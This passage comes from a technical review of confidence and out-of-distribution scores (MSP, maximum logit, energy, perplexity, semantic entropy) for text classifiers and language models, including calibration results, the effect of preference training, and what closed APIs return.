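"Out-of-distribution" is also hard to define for a model trained on much of the web. Its training data touch on almost every subject, and its tokens can spell any answer, so no input falls outside its classes. As a substitute, *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) measures how typical a question is by the average log-probability that the model gives to its words. But a typical question can be unanswerable ("What number am I thinking of?"), and a model can answer an unusual one correctly.

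### Text classifiers

A text classifier with a fixed list of classes can use the scores unchanged. Voice assistants, for example, sort requests into intents such as setting an alarm or checking the weather. In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) had annotators write 4,590 requests that fitted none of an assistant's intents. The researchers also ran the more common test, which withholds some intents from training, on a different dataset. The table gives AUROCs.

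| Score | Requests written by annotators | Withheld intents |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 93.5% |
| MSP, temperature 1000 | 76.9% | 94.3% |
| Distance from class frequencies | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Generative classifier | 98.2% | 94.2% |

The third score measures how far the softmax probabilities are from each intent's share of the training data. It helps most when some intents are much more common than others. Kang and colleagues found that outputs move closer to these shares as inputs become less familiar. If three quarters of the training requests are about the weather, an output that matches the shares has an MSP of 0.75, which looks fairly confident. The third score for the same output is zero, which correctly marks the input as unfamiliar.

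The generative classifier estimates how probable the words of a request are, and corrects for common word patterns using a second model trained on scrambled requests. It did best on the annotators' requests, but it requires extra training. ODIN's change to the input can't be applied directly to text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel value can.

Logit scores also did poorly in Li and colleagues' more recent tests with BART. Researchers now use general language models as classifiers too, by giving them a list of labels. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested this approach on tasks from seven political science studies, such as judging which of two parties is further to the right. On that task, 74% of the probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights. JEV, a commercial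 model that returns a probability for each label instead of text, was better calibrated than Luna on all eight tasks compared, but not consistently better than Qwen. These tests included no unfamiliar classes.

### Multiple-choice questions

When a model has to reply with a single letter, its whole answer is one token. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) recorded the MSP and the maximum logit at that token for 14 chat models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR, Yi and GPT families. The questions came from five datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), MMLU (academic and professional subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out whom a sentence refers to).

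They also let the models abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and abstaining scored zero. For some of the models, the table shows points per 100 questions and AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit | Points, always answering | Points, abstaining by MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% | −112.9 | −2.7 |
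| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% | −25.1 | 7.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | not available | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | not available | 60.0 | 65.2 |

A system that never answers scores zero, so Falcon 7B's improvement means little. GPT-3.5 Turbo's improvement is more useful because its final score is well above zero.

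If the probabilities were calibrated, Chow's rule would put the threshold at two thirds for this scoring. But most of the models were overconfident, so Plaut and colleagues chose each threshold using 20 labelled questions. This worked almost as well as using half the questions, but using ten gave much worse results.

More accurate models had higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83 for the MSP, but they were not significantly better calibrated. The MSP beat the maximum logit on ten of the 12 models for which both were available. It was also usually better at detecting image classifiers' errors. The rankings were generally useful, but WinoGrande was an exception. The models answered 59% of its questions correctly, about the same share as on HellaSwag, but the MSP's average AUROC was only 58%.

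*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models' confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Using the probability a model gave its answer letter, the AUROC ranged from 71% for the small Phi-3-Mini to 87% for GPT-4o. It was only 51% to 70% when the models stated their confidence as a number. The useful thresholds for the letter probability were very high. GPT-4o's best threshold rounded to 100%, and 98% of its answers above that threshold were correct, compared with 66% below it. On a Chinese exam, the AUROC for Phi-3-Mini's letter probability fell to 56%.

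By contrast, Tao (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that confidence expressed in words rather than numbers consistently did better than token probabilities. Tao also found that high accuracy does not imply reliable uncertainty estimates, so the trend among the 14 chat models may not hold for every new model.

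A threshold that works on one kind of question can also fail on another. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.90. On Spanish exam questions, 76% of JEV's answers met this threshold, and 98.5% of those were right. On descriptions of difficult cases with up to 18 possible diagnoses, only 25% met it, and 84.6% of those were right. GPT-6 Luna was more accurate, with 95.5% of its accepted diagnoses correct.

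The study also included 18 cases in which the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. These cases resemble inputs from an unfamiliar class, since every available answer is wrong. The threshold still accepted at least one answer from six of the nine model set-ups, though some of these wrote their probabilities as text instead of computing them from logits. Adding "None of the above" as an option helped little. GPT-6 Luna chose it in four of the 18 cases, and the larger GPT-6 Sol never did.

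### What preference training does to the probabilities

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in text, using the cross-entropy loss, which encourages calibration. On part of MMLU, GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.007 after this training and 0.074 after further training, according to OpenAI figures that Denney and DiGiuseppe cite.

That further training often includes preference training. People compare pairs of replies, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model learns to produce replies that earn a high reward. A simplified case shows how this can inflate probabilities. Suppose answer A has a 0.7 chance of being right and B has a 0.3 chance, and only right answers earn a reward of 1. If the model chooses A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

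$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is highest when $p$ is 1, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $q_i$ is the original probability of answer $i$, $r_i$ its average reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best new probabilities are proportional to

$$q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, an original probability of 0.7 becomes 0.99 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.92. The new probabilities are overconfident, but their order is unchanged. This may be why the MSP can still rank answers after calibration has deteriorated, and why a temperature above 1 can restore much of the calibration. Real reward models can add to the overconfidence. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite evidence that these models score replies higher when they state high confidence, regardless of quality.

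In practice the ranking can suffer too. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared original models with versions trained to follow instructions, on four multiple-choice datasets. Many of the instruction-trained versions put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, though Mistral's did not. Among models that write out their reasoning before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also did this, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread the probability more widely. The comparison can't show which training step caused these differences.

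The usual calibration measure can fail to show this collapse. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 0.9, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 50% and no threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

When the probabilities still vary, labelled answers can correct them. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports substantial improvements on mathematical questions from two standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling passes each score through an S-shaped curve, which normally leaves the scores' ranking unchanged.

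### Free-form answers

For a sentence or a paragraph, the nearest equivalent of the MSP is perplexity, which averages over the probabilities $p_t$ of the $T$ tokens in the answer:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a perplexity of 1.41. A lower value means the model is more confident in its answer, and the minimum is 1.

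Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether perplexity detects unfamiliar inputs. They gave other kinds of text to a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. They also tested the MSP and the energy score, averaged over the tokens of each summary. The last column shows a score that compares the summary's activations with those for the training summaries and for general web text. The figures are AUROCs.

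| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Average MSP | Average energy score | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 34.3% | 46.0% | 95.8% |
| Articles from other news publishers | 66.5% | 61.6% | 59.2% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 87.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| Forum conversations | 80.0% | 71.5% | 89.9% | 99.3% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 82.6% | 98.1% | 99.8% |

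For summarisation, the energy score detected dialogues and stories well, but all three output scores were worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles. For translation from English to French, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 34% to 66% over nine test sets. One likely reason for the poor results is that much of a sentence is easy to predict from the words already written, whatever the input was. For example, the summarising model sometimes gave "All images are copyrighted" as its whole summary of a CNN article, and the rest of a stock phrase like this is easy to predict after the first few words.

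Perplexity also predicted quality less well on unfamiliar texts. Its rank correlation with people's ratings of the summaries was 0.26 for BBC articles and 0.07 for chat dialogues. Across all the texts, combining perplexity with the relative distance raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.42. Computing the distance requires access to activations and a sample of the training data, which users of a commercial model rarely have.

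Most newer work on free-form answers tries to detect false statements. Performance depends heavily on how a method combines token probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports one test in which the AUROC was 71.0% for perplexity, 67.6% for the probability of the whole sequence and 47.6% for a score based on the maximum token probability. The maximum-probability score may have done poorly because almost any long answer contains a nearly certain token.

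Another approach uses only the first token that carries content, skipping openings such as "Answer:". *The First Token Knows* (2026) takes the 100 most probable tokens at that position and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It then computes

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log 100}$$

This score is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. An even split between "Sydney" and "Canberra" gives 0.85, so the score is not the probability that the answer is right.

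Semantic entropy deals with different wordings by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. It is high when the probability is spread over many groups. But if a model answers "Sydney" five times when asked for Australia's capital, there is only one group and the entropy is zero, which wrongly indicates a reliable answer.

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to catch such cases with raw logits. They average the logits of the chosen tokens within each answer, add up these averages over the answers in a group, and divide by the total number of answers sampled. A higher result means a more reliable answer. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones improved for both models they tested.

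| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy | Semantic energy, one group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, English | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% |

The last column covers questions whose sampled answers all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy is always zero there, so its AUROC is 50% and any informative score would beat it. Semantic entropy was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show that logits work better than the log-probabilities of the same tokens. The theoretical case for logits has the same gap as the density argument for the energy score, because the training loss doesn't fix the logits' overall level.

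*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports that an energy score, computed from raw logits, ranked scientific hypotheses better than a language model that was asked to judge them. In Müller and colleagues' tests on long scientific answers, however, the only well-calibrated method sampled ten answers per question and measured how often they agreed, without using logits. This takes about ten times as much computation as answering once.

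### What closed interfaces return

Many developers use language models through a company's API, which may not return the logits or probabilities these scores need. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that for GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position, and none when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic returns no token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to exclude Claude and Gemini from their study because they could not get these probabilities.

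The maximum logit and the energy score cannot be calculated from even a complete list of probabilities, because the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. This is why the table of chat models has no maximum-logit results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The MSP and perplexity need only the probabilities of the chosen tokens. If the interface does not return those either, a developer can sample several answers and check whether they agree, or ask the model to state its confidence. OpenAI's newer Decisions API, which Madrid-García and colleagues used for GPT-6 Luna, returns a probability for every option the user lists, but no logits and no probability that the right answer is missing from the list.
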